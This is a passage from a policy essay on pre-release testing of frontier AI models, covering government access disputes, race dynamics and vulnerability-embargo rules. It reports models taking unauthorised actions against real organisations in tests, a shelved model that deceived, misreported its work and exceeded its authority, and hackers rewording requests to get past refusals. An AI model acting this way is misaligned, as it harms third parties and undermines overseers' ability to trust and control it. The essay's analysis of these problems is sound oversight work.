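British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITPro. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), also citing the Financial Times, says the decision caused concern inside both the government and the institute. Publicly, the Cabinet Office stressed that it was still working with Anthropic and that the risks cross national borders.

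The US government's role became public later that month.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without early access for UK AISI |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI has tested |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports a White House request to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US has tested them |
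| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the US has reversed the request |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2, with UK AISI's tests in its system card |

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners. The official also gave the simpler reason that the developers are American and the government already did this "with every new frontier model".

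It isn't certain that this policy explains the restricted access to Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and Anthropic had described the model as available only to a set of US organisations while it coordinated wider access with the government. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's decision to let UK AISI test Astra is consistent with the official's account if US officials had already finished with the model, because the request was only for the US to go first.

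*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with the three models launched on 22 September. Once those models were on sale, UK AISI could use them like any other customer, but ordinary access comes with the safeguards on and too late to affect the launch.

A tester that is only asked to wait can still lose its chance to test a model before launch. Suppose a developer gives the US government a finished model on 1 September and plans to launch it on 1 October. If UK AISI has to wait for the US review to finish, and that review takes all 30 days, UK AISI gets no time before launch. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as CAISI and UK AISI had done with other models.

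The American argument is reasonable when it comes to a head start on defense. If a new model can break into power grids, a government will want to protect its own grid before many other people have the model. The argument is much weaker when early access is only for measuring what the model can do. A few British evaluators using a model through an interface don't noticeably delay American defenders, and may find something that helps those defenders.

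Officials could have based a better argument on UK AISI's own record. In its July cyber tests, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nolan. A government might reasonably have asked for stronger controls on the institute's tests before sending it another model. But the official's published reasons didn't mention these actions. American testing was not obviously safer, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models breached other companies' systems during tests.

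Excluding UK AISI also removed an independent check of the kind that had led OpenAI to repair GPT-5's biological safeguards. Mythos 5.1 did get outside testing from METR, but METR concentrates on loss of control and doesn't replace a government team that attacks safeguards. The exclusion may also have left a gap in the institute's records. Taylor and colleagues have used its tests of unreleased models since May to track whether AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, and a missing model makes the trend harder to see.

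The reversal came less than three weeks after Politico's report. American developers could again give Britain early access without defying the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on a Telegraph report. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters.

Later events support the Telegraph's report. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section of Anthropic's system card for those models that covers UK AISI's testing. In December, UK AISI published results from its pre-release tests of models including a version of Mythos 5.2. Britain had therefore regained early access to Anthropic's most capable model.

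It is unknown how long UK AISI had to test the model, because neither it nor Anthropic has said when its access began. If access began only after the Telegraph's report, UK AISI had at most 29 days before the launch on 9 November, but it may have received the model before the newspaper learned of the change. METR had been observing a snapshot since at least 23 September, 18 days before the report.

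The change also left Britain's position almost as fragile as before. The administration had made an informal request and then dropped it, and could make another before the next launch.

### What other governments tried

Britain responded partly by seeking rules that don't depend on a single company or US administration. As the White House reversed the request, British ministers were preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

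The European Union already has a legal route to model access. RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which lets the AI Office request documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts. The Act is public, so developers can read the conditions. But it mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market, so it is more useful for inspecting a model than for seeing one early. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. They can be more open with UK AISI, which can't fine them.

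Governments can also share findings without sharing the model. UK AISI's agreement with its Australian counterpart in May covers evaluation methods and research results, and UK AISI's announcements also list a joint statement with Germany on 30 June. Through such agreements, an excluded government could learn what a new model can do, if the tester's contract with the developer allows it. But the agreements don't let that government's software companies use the model early, so those companies still lack the head start.

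Others turned to the companies directly. At the G7 summit in June, European leaders met Trump and the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. According to RUSI, they didn't discuss the export-control directive, and the meeting produced little beyond remarks about collaboration. Earlier that month, Anthropic had given more organisations, including European ones, access to Mythos on the day Trump signed the executive order. Ten days later, the directive barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

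### Do excluded parties turn to rivals or open weights?

RUSI argues that restricting access encourages other countries to rely on open-weight models and build their own. A ministry in Chile or Indonesia that could lose access to a service overnight has good reason to want a model it can run on its own computers.

The evidence that the 2026 restrictions led regions to build their own models is weak, though. RUSI points to several regional models, including Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Falcon in the Middle East. But Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and four months before the directive, and the other two are older. The restrictions may have encouraged these projects to continue, but didn't prompt them.

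RUSI also notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national programme builds on it. This shows demand for open weights but not its cause. People also choose open models because they cost less, handle local languages better after further training, or let users keep private data in-house. Separating these motives would require data on what the same customers used before and after a restriction. The 19 days without Fable 5 would have been a good natural experiment, but RUSI gives no figures on what Anthropic's customers used instead.

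The timing fits better for a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, which announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model around the time of the directive. RUSI writes that the cut-off fuelled the wider push for sovereignty, but defence companies were probably negotiating such a project well before June.

The clearest example of someone switching models because of a restriction is Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. But it switched because of refusals, not because it was left off a partner list, and one company's choice in an emergency can't show what governments or banks usually do.

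For organisations that only want the strongest available model, another developer's closed model is a better alternative than open weights. A bank left out of Project Glasswing in April could have used GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month and which did about as well as Mythos Preview on some of UK AISI's tests. An open-weight model of similar strength was still months away. Customers excluded by one developer therefore seem more likely to turn to another closed developer first, although a government that controls both companies' partner lists can block that option for the riskiest work.

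Excluding an organisation from a two-week preview gives it little reason to change supplier. The June directive gave foreign customers a much stronger reason, because it took away a product they were already using. Open weights become more attractive when customers fear losing access altogether. No government can switch off a copy that a hospital in Kenya already has, so the hospital might accept a model several months behind the best.

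## Does a rival's release make a developer's own testing pointless?

When a rival releases an equally capable model, a developer still has much more reason to test its own model than to hold it back. Holding it back often achieves little, because customers and attackers who can't get it can often get a similar one from the rival.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds when others like it are already public:

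marginal risk = risk with both models public − risk with only the rival's model public

The argument has five steps.

1. A rival has released a model that is equally good at some dangerous task, such as breaking into networks.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model can use the rival's.
3. Holding back a second model therefore prevents little harm.
4. Delay has a cost, because customers go without the model and its developer loses sales.
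5. So the developer should release the model without waiting.

The first two steps are factual claims about two particular models. A developer can't know whether they are true until someone has tested its own model.

### Fable 5 and the open letter

The most prominent use of this argument came in June 2026, after the Commerce Department's directive had led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, led an open letter against the directive. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories two days after the directive, including the computer scientist Paul Vixie and the head of the security firm Sophos. The signatories wrote that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

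In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos said that Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get their results from Fable 5, but that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 would produce the same results for anyone who asked, because neither had a classifier that screened users' prompts. He said Chinese models could produce them too.

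Stamos didn't apply this argument to everything the government had withdrawn. He thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and especially good at writing working exploits. Amazon hadn't claimed that it could get Fable 5 to search a huge code base for hours and then build a complete attack, which Mythos could do. Stamos wanted written rules that restricted only that ability. His argument held for Fable 5 as Amazon had jailbroken it, but not for Mythos 5. It was also an argument against taking a model off the market, not against testing one before release.

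Uren's Lawfare article, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), goes further. It calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. Its main evidence is Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in late January 2026. An independent evaluation found it competitive on structured security tasks with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had come out one to two months earlier.

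In the same evaluation, Kimi 2.5 was weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skills that had worried people about Mythos. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind, so the debate about Mythos wasn't yet moot in June. Uren's evidence better supports his claim that ordinary hacking no longer requires a leading model.

He also describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and said he had permission.

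Uren concludes that a model can't tell criminal hacking from legitimate security work without knowing the user's intent, and that this hacker could now do the same with a model on his own computer. Both points seem right. But some attackers, including this one, use hosted models, where a developer can monitor accounts over time and close them. This hacker was careless enough to leave a CV behind, so better monitoring might well have caught him, and he might not have bothered to set up a model of his own.

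### What is left of each purpose?

The marginal-risk argument is strongest against prolonging a head start. Once attackers can use an equally capable model, withholding a second one from the public gives defenders no extra time. It may also hurt defenders who aren't partners. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, made this point about Fable 5, saying that the prompts worked because defenders make the same requests every day, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs.

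Longer exclusive access may not help the partners much either. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the scarce resource was people who could sort through reported flaws and patch them. By late May, people had reported flaws across 281 open-source projects, but maintainers had patched only 97 of them. If a rival's model comes out at that point, keeping the first model private for another month does little for a maintainer with a long queue, who mainly needs help writing and checking patches.

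A rival's release weakens the case for measurement much less. A developer still needs measurements to show that its own model adds little risk, and the tests have to cover the particular task in question. For example, Fable 5 and its rivals would have scored similarly on finding single bugs, but Mythos could have scored far higher on complete attacks.

Tests of a rival's model reveal even less about how a developer's own model will behave. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol could not have shown UK AISI how readily Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Even a company's own previous model can be a poor guide. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released, did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authority and was honest about what it had done.

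The value of fixing a flaw after a rival's release depends partly on whether the danger comes from the user or from the model. An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, so a rival with weak safeguards reduces the value of fixing a jailbreak. The size of the reduction depends on how many attackers switch. Fewer will switch if the rival's model is as capable but costs 20 times as much to run, or requires hardware that most criminals don't have. The number of users also matters, because a jailbreak for a product with hundreds of millions of accounts is available to many more casual offenders than one for an obscure rival.

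A model that misbehaves on its own is different, because its harms add to those of its rivals. Suppose that once in every million tasks, an agent does something harmful that its user never asked for, and that users give it 20 million tasks a day. Fixing the agent prevents about 20 incidents a day, even if a rival's agent has the same flaw. Step 2 of the argument is about people choosing a model to misuse, so it doesn't apply to these accidents.

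### When every developer waits for the others

Even for misuse, an argument can be right for each developer but wrong for all of them together. Suppose three equally capable hosted models are public, all with weak safeguards, and criminals carry out 30 successful attacks a month with each. If one developer fixes its safeguards, criminals carry out 25 of those 30 attacks with the other models instead. The fix prevents five attacks a month, so the developer may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the expense.

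The other two developers can make the same calculation. Fixing all three developers' models could prevent nearly all 90 attacks a month, because the attackers would have no other model to switch to. The three separate estimates add up to only 15 because each developer treats the others' weak safeguards as fixed, when the others are keeping them weak for the same reason.

If an open-weight model with the same skills is also available for download, the three developers can't do much to stop determined attackers, even by acting together. They can still stop attacks that need more skill than the open-weight model has, and deter attackers who can't run it.

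Strictly speaking, the argument that a rival's release makes testing pointless applies only to the second developer to release a dangerous model, since the first adds a great deal of risk. If every developer waited for another to go first, nobody would release one and the argument would never apply. The problem arises when a developer counts a release it only expects. Suppose two companies each plan to test until May, but each suspects that the other will launch in April. Both then launch in April, and each can cite the other's launch as proof that waiting would have been useless.

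OpenAI has acknowledged that one company cannot solve this problem alone. It has offered to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories and to push for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how such pressure affects safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. They published the model in a journal in 2016. It has four main variables:

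- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the AI works safely, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the other teams get 1 − e. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

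In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

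s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(en). This chance rises with the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e), and falls as μ rises, because a high μ means that winning depends more on skill than on taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

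| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every column, the risk of disaster rises with more teams and with more information, although the last two columns are nearly equal with five teams. Neither pattern always holds. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took a gamble. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Full information can also be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

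In the full-information case, which most resembles developers at parity, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and none when the lead is zero. A developer that behaved like this would test its model carefully only when no rival was close.

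This also suggests a drawback to publishing test results, since a developer that sees how close its rivals are may hurry. But developers can learn a lot about a released model by using it, so keeping the results secret would probably do little to slow them down.

Several of the race model's assumptions fail in 2026, the most important being that the race has one winner and then ends. OpenAI and Anthropic each launched several models in September alone, and a company that came second on a benchmark could still sell its model. Developers have much less reason to fear losing a few weeks to testing when another launch will follow the next month.

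The model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. With several AI systems on sale, a flaw in any of them can hurt people, even if the leading developer is careful. However, the accidents so far have been smaller than the single disaster in the model, and developers have been able to learn from them.

Finally, safety in the model only slows a team down. Real customers who let an agent read their email and make purchases have good reason to pay for one that follows instructions. Governments can also punish carelessness. In another post, Luta Security complained that after the action against Anthropic, every US developer was under pressure to make its safeguards overly sensitive, whereas the race in the model pushes developers to take fewer precautions. The model shows how competition can weaken precautions, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

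### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) turns the marginal-risk argument into company policy. The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area such as cybersecurity or biology, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

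- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Its last condition prevents a complete race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of its least careful rival. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and OpenAI normally required 90. If a rival released a comparable model with safeguards scoring 40, this condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 41. The first condition might not prevent that, because it depends on how much risk OpenAI would add by itself, a calculation that misleads developers when they all make it separately.

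The clause applies to safeguards and doesn't excuse OpenAI from testing. Every model the framework covers still goes through capability tests before deployment, and OpenAI would need the results to know whether its model had reached the same level as the rival's.

Rivals can also influence a release even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and their safeguards when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Only the clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge a change publicly, so the group could give some weight to a rival's release in an ordinary decision, and outsiders might never know.

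OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Under this framework, OpenAI bases its decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given the scale and probability of harm, with no exception for a rival's careless release. DeepSeek, by contrast, uses rivals' models under its December policy to decide how much scrutiny its own open weights need, even when no rival has behaved unusually badly.

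It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used its clause. Its most detailed recent account of its safeguards, from August 2026, describes stricter requirements and doesn't mention relaxing any because of a rival. The 2025 framework may also be a poor guide to current practice. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI declared on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, it still linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework.

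### How have developers behaved?

In April 2025, when OpenAI published the clause, The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The race model would predict this, but automation is another possible explanation, since an automated test can take less time without being worse. According to OpenAI's framework, the company was releasing improved models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert reviews from time to time.

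METR got more time with GPT-5 than with o1-preview, so outside testing didn't steadily shrink either. To show that competition caused the cuts, the reports would have to compare launches of similar models when a rival was about to release and when none was, which they don't do.

A dispute in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper was right, OpenAI could have moved safety staff elsewhere without reducing their work.

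In June, while Anthropic's newest models were offline, OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive. The updated model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The timing alone doesn't show whether OpenAI was taking advantage of the absence of Anthropic's models or had planned the update months earlier.

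Other decisions in 2026 went against the pressure to hurry. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. It accepted the delays and extra computing four days after Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3. However, OpenAI's own models had recently broken into Hugging Face, so it had a strong reason to slow down regardless of what its rivals were doing.

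The clearest case is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, six days after Anthropic, a close rival, launched Opus 5.5. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

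OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer under heavy competition can still act on a bad test result. It doesn't show that competition has little effect, because OpenAI had less to lose than it might have. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that month. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra. The flaws would also have hurt OpenAI's customers, who don't want an agent that misreports its work, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice.

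A harder test would be a model that served its customers well but helped criminals attack other people, released when a rival already sold something just as dangerous. GPT-6 Astra came fairly close to this case. OpenAI blocked the public from using it to write exploits, even though Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights six days before Astra's launch. The block probably cost OpenAI some business and mostly protected people who weren't its customers. But GLM-5.3 was well behind the leading models at writing exploits, so OpenAI wasn't yet withholding an ability that attackers could get elsewhere.

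## Which rules would keep testing windows working among several developers?

A good rule can keep testing going after a rival catches up, though no rule can prevent that. Security researchers faced a similar problem with embargoes, so they limited how long a flaw can stay secret and decided in advance what to do if it leaks.

### How security researchers limit secrecy

Project Zero, the Google team that reported Meltdown and Spectre, normally publishes a flaw after 90 days, whether or not a fix exists. For more than a decade before adopting this deadline, its researchers let software makers decide when a flaw was published. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019).

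A maker that ships a fix in time gets another 30 days before the details are published, so that users can install the fix. A maker that needs slightly longer can get up to 14 extra days if it commits to finishing in that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extra two weeks. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. Makers can usually meet the deadline, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it made them faster. The team also compared reports on the same product over seven years and found that its maker responded 40% faster. That is better evidence of the deadline's effect, though the maker may have had other reasons to improve, and Google was judging its own policy.

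In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the supplier, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the team wanted to shorten the delay between a supplier finishing a fix and other companies building it into their products. Those companies can now ask the supplier what is coming. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed reports sent to Apple on 30 October with deadlines of 28 January.

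Willis argued that such a notice doesn't materially help attackers. That was reasonable in 2025, but it is less certain now because an attacker can cheaply use a model to search the named product for flaws.

The linux-distros list has a much shorter limit of 14 days. Deslauriers (2012), an engineer at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, objected that even a week was a short time to prepare and test updates. Solar Designer replied that short embargoes get fixes to users sooner and leave less time for leaks or rediscovery. Both had a point. But a limit that is too short can lead people to bypass the scheme, as some later did by handling a difficult flaw privately and telling the list only when it was nearly solved.

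Members of the list must keep a flaw secret until the agreed date. That duty ends early if there is what Openwall calls "substantially complete publication by others", because attackers would then already know about the flaw. Reporters can still hold back a working exploit for up to 30 days after they publish the flaw.

### What a deadline does to a software maker

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who sets the deadline for disclosing a vulnerability and a software maker who decides when to patch it. The maker pays for the patch but bears only part of its users' losses, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone. The planner can speed up the patch by shortening the protected period before disclosure, and the maker then sometimes releases it exactly on the deadline. A longer period doesn't always produce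 a better patch.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, patching a flaw in t days costs the maker $8.1 million divided by t, because working faster takes more engineers. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $9,000 a day once it is public but unpatched. The maker bears a quarter of those losses.

| Deadline | Maker patches on | Total cost to maker and users |
|---|---|---|
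| None | Day 180 | $225,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $180,000 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | $435,000 |

With no deadline, the maker takes 180 days to fix the flaw, the value of t that minimises 8,100/t + t/4. Counting all of the users' losses, the best time is 90 days. A 90-day deadline gets the maker to fix the flaw by then, but a 30-day deadline is worse than none, because the maker misses it and leaves the flaw public and unfixed for a month.

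The data also suggest that publication speeds up patching. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that a maker's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment was nearly two and a half times as high once the flaw was public. If that chance started at 1% a day, the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 40. The study couldn't assign flaws to publication at random, so part of the effect may come from differences between the flaws. It also measured what happened after publication, not the effect of a deadline that makers know about in advance.

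An embargo needs a maximum length because software makers are tempted to finish patches late. AI developers are instead tempted to release models early, so a testing window needs a minimum length. It may also need a maximum, so that a government can't delay a model indefinitely. Executive Order 14409 sets only a maximum.

The 90-day deadline does carry over to weaknesses in safeguards. A tester who reports a jailbreak could agree with the developer to disclose the jailbreak's existence and severity after 90 days, whether or not it has been fixed. The tester should probably keep the prompt private, because developers often can't fix a jailbreak as completely as a software bug.

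### When a flaw affects many companies

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, worked with the US government on advice for flaws that affect many companies. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) recommends publishing timelines in advance and choosing one lead when several coordinators are involved. It also suggests that a group can expel a member that leaks.

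FIRST's examples show why companies need to hear about each other's fixes. In 1999, one DNS program already had a protection against Kaminsky's attack, but many others lacked it until the attack became practical in 2008. People rediscovered httpoxy, a web server flaw, many times after 2001, but nobody investigated it widely across similar products until 2016.

AI developers could easily repeat this mistake. A jailbreak that a tester finds in one company's model may well work on a rival's. FIRST warns that a company may keep such information from its peers for competitive advantage. A neutral tester such as UK AISI could pass on the jailbreak without revealing anything else about the model, if its contracts allow it.

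When many companies are involved and secrecy is hard to maintain, FIRST suggests giving the public a limited warning. In April 2016, for example, the OpenSSL project announced that fixes for serious flaws would arrive five days later. Administrators could set aside time for the fixes, and the announcement didn't reveal how to exploit the flaws. An AI developer could similarly announce the date a model with strong hacking skills will go on sale, so that defenders know when to be ready.

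### What the equivalent rules for AI could look like

The simplest rule is a common minimum testing period. If every developer gave testers at least 20 business days, none would lose sales to a rival that allowed only three days. The burden would depend on how often developers release models. OpenAI launched three models in September 2026, so the rule would need an exemption for minor updates, and developers would argue about what counts as minor.

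Developers that agree among themselves to delay their models could break competition law, because they may look like a cartel whatever their reasons. The risk is lower if a government or an independent standards body sets the minimum testing window and each developer arranges its dates separately with the testers. Developers then don't need to tell each other when they plan to launch.

Developers could also agree on a response to a rival's release, modelled on the linux-distros rule. Once a comparable model with weaker safeguards is available, a developer would end its partners' exclusive access and give its model to additional vetted defenders, while continuing its tests. Developers would have to put this rule in writing beforehand, since one that decides after a rival's release has a strong incentive to call the rival's model comparable and skip the remaining tests.

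Someone independent then has to judge whether the rival's model is comparable. Even a quick assessment, like the one of Kimi K3, takes about a week. Defenders can't wait that long if the model is dangerous, so the extra access should start provisionally, and the testers can correct the judgment later.

Thresholds set by capability would treat every developer alike. A model that can build a complete exploit against a well-defended browser would need testing whether OpenAI or a university made it, and whether the developer planned to sell access or publish the weights. The threshold would also stay fixed when someone released a more dangerous model, unlike the tiers in DeepSeek's December policy. By contrast, the White House has exempted open-weight models for now.

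The leading developers know most about where such a threshold should be, so they could set it where it burdens their competitors. The Federation of American Scientists proposes government research centres as assessors. These centres would be less exposed to this influence, because their contracts restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers' money.

Giving testers access to checkpoints during training would let them start before the model is finished. Earlier access is especially useful for finding problems that can do harm inside the company, such as an agent that breaks out of its test environment. But a developer could choose an unrepresentative checkpoint, so testers should pick the dates themselves and compare the last checkpoint with the released model. Each additional checkpoint also takes up the developer's staff time and gives outsiders another chance to leak something.

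Testing after release avoids most of the competitive pressure because it doesn't delay a launch. It works well for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it can only serve as a warning.

### Gold Eagle and the order's clearinghouse

The US government has already set up one kind of shared institution. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the Federal Register, its tasks include confirming flaws, keeping different groups' searches from interfering with each other, and prioritizing patches.

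The government launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said the programme had already begun taking in reports of flaws. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything.

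Experts told Geller (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems about right. Maintainers were short of time before Gold Eagle existed, and another list of flaws doesn't give them more time, though a good ranking saves them some.

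Duplicate reports could improve the ranking by showing which flaws are easiest to find. Gold Eagle aims to reduce duplicate scanning, which saves money but would also remove some of this information. As a reasonable compromise, several groups could all search the same small sample of code and divide up the rest.

A thief who broke into a central store of unpatched flaws could get thousands of them at once. The store also involves the NSA, which breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. The order doesn't specify whether agencies may use a flaw before its maker fixes it, so foreign maintainers have the same reason to be suspicious as critics of China's reporting rule had. Gold Eagle could adopt and publish the linux-distros rule, which bars members from using a report for almost any purpose other than getting the flaw fixed.

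### One case under each rule

Suppose developers A, B and C have models that are equally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A has started a 30-day window, in which testers study its model and partners use it to search their own software for flaws. B and C haven't started theirs. On day 10, developer D, which is outside the scheme, publishes the weights of a model that is just as good.

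Suppose also that A's partners find five flaws a day and take ten days to patch each one. By day 30 they would have patched 100 flaws. On day 10 they would know of 50 and have patched none.

Two of the rules change those numbers. If partners had a weaker checkpoint for the 30 days before the window and used it to find three flaws a day, they would have patched all 90 flaws by day 10. If a clearinghouse shortened patching from ten days to six, partners would have patched the 20 flaws they found in the first four days of the window by day 10.

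| Rule | Measurement | Repair | Head start on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common rule | Ends on day 10 if A releases at once | A ships only the fixes it has finished | 0 flaws patched, 50 open |
| Minimum of 20 business days | A's tests continue for about 18 more days; B and C must test too | A keeps fixing; D's model doesn't change | 0 patched, 50 open |
| Agreed response to a rival | A's tests continue, and testers also examine D's model | A keeps fixing, starting with faults in its own model's behaviour | 0 patched, 50 open, but more defenders get A's model |
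| Capability threshold for everyone | Covers D's model only if D accepts the rule or the law reaches it | D might train in more refusals, which users can remove | Unchanged, unless the rule delays D |
| Checkpoints from 30 days earlier | Testers have had 40 days instead of 10 | A has had longer to fix serious faults | 90 patched, 50 open |
| Testing after release | Continues on A's model and D's | Works for A's hosted model but not for copies of D's | 0 patched, 50 open |
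| Clearinghouse | Little change | Little change | 20 patched, 30 open |

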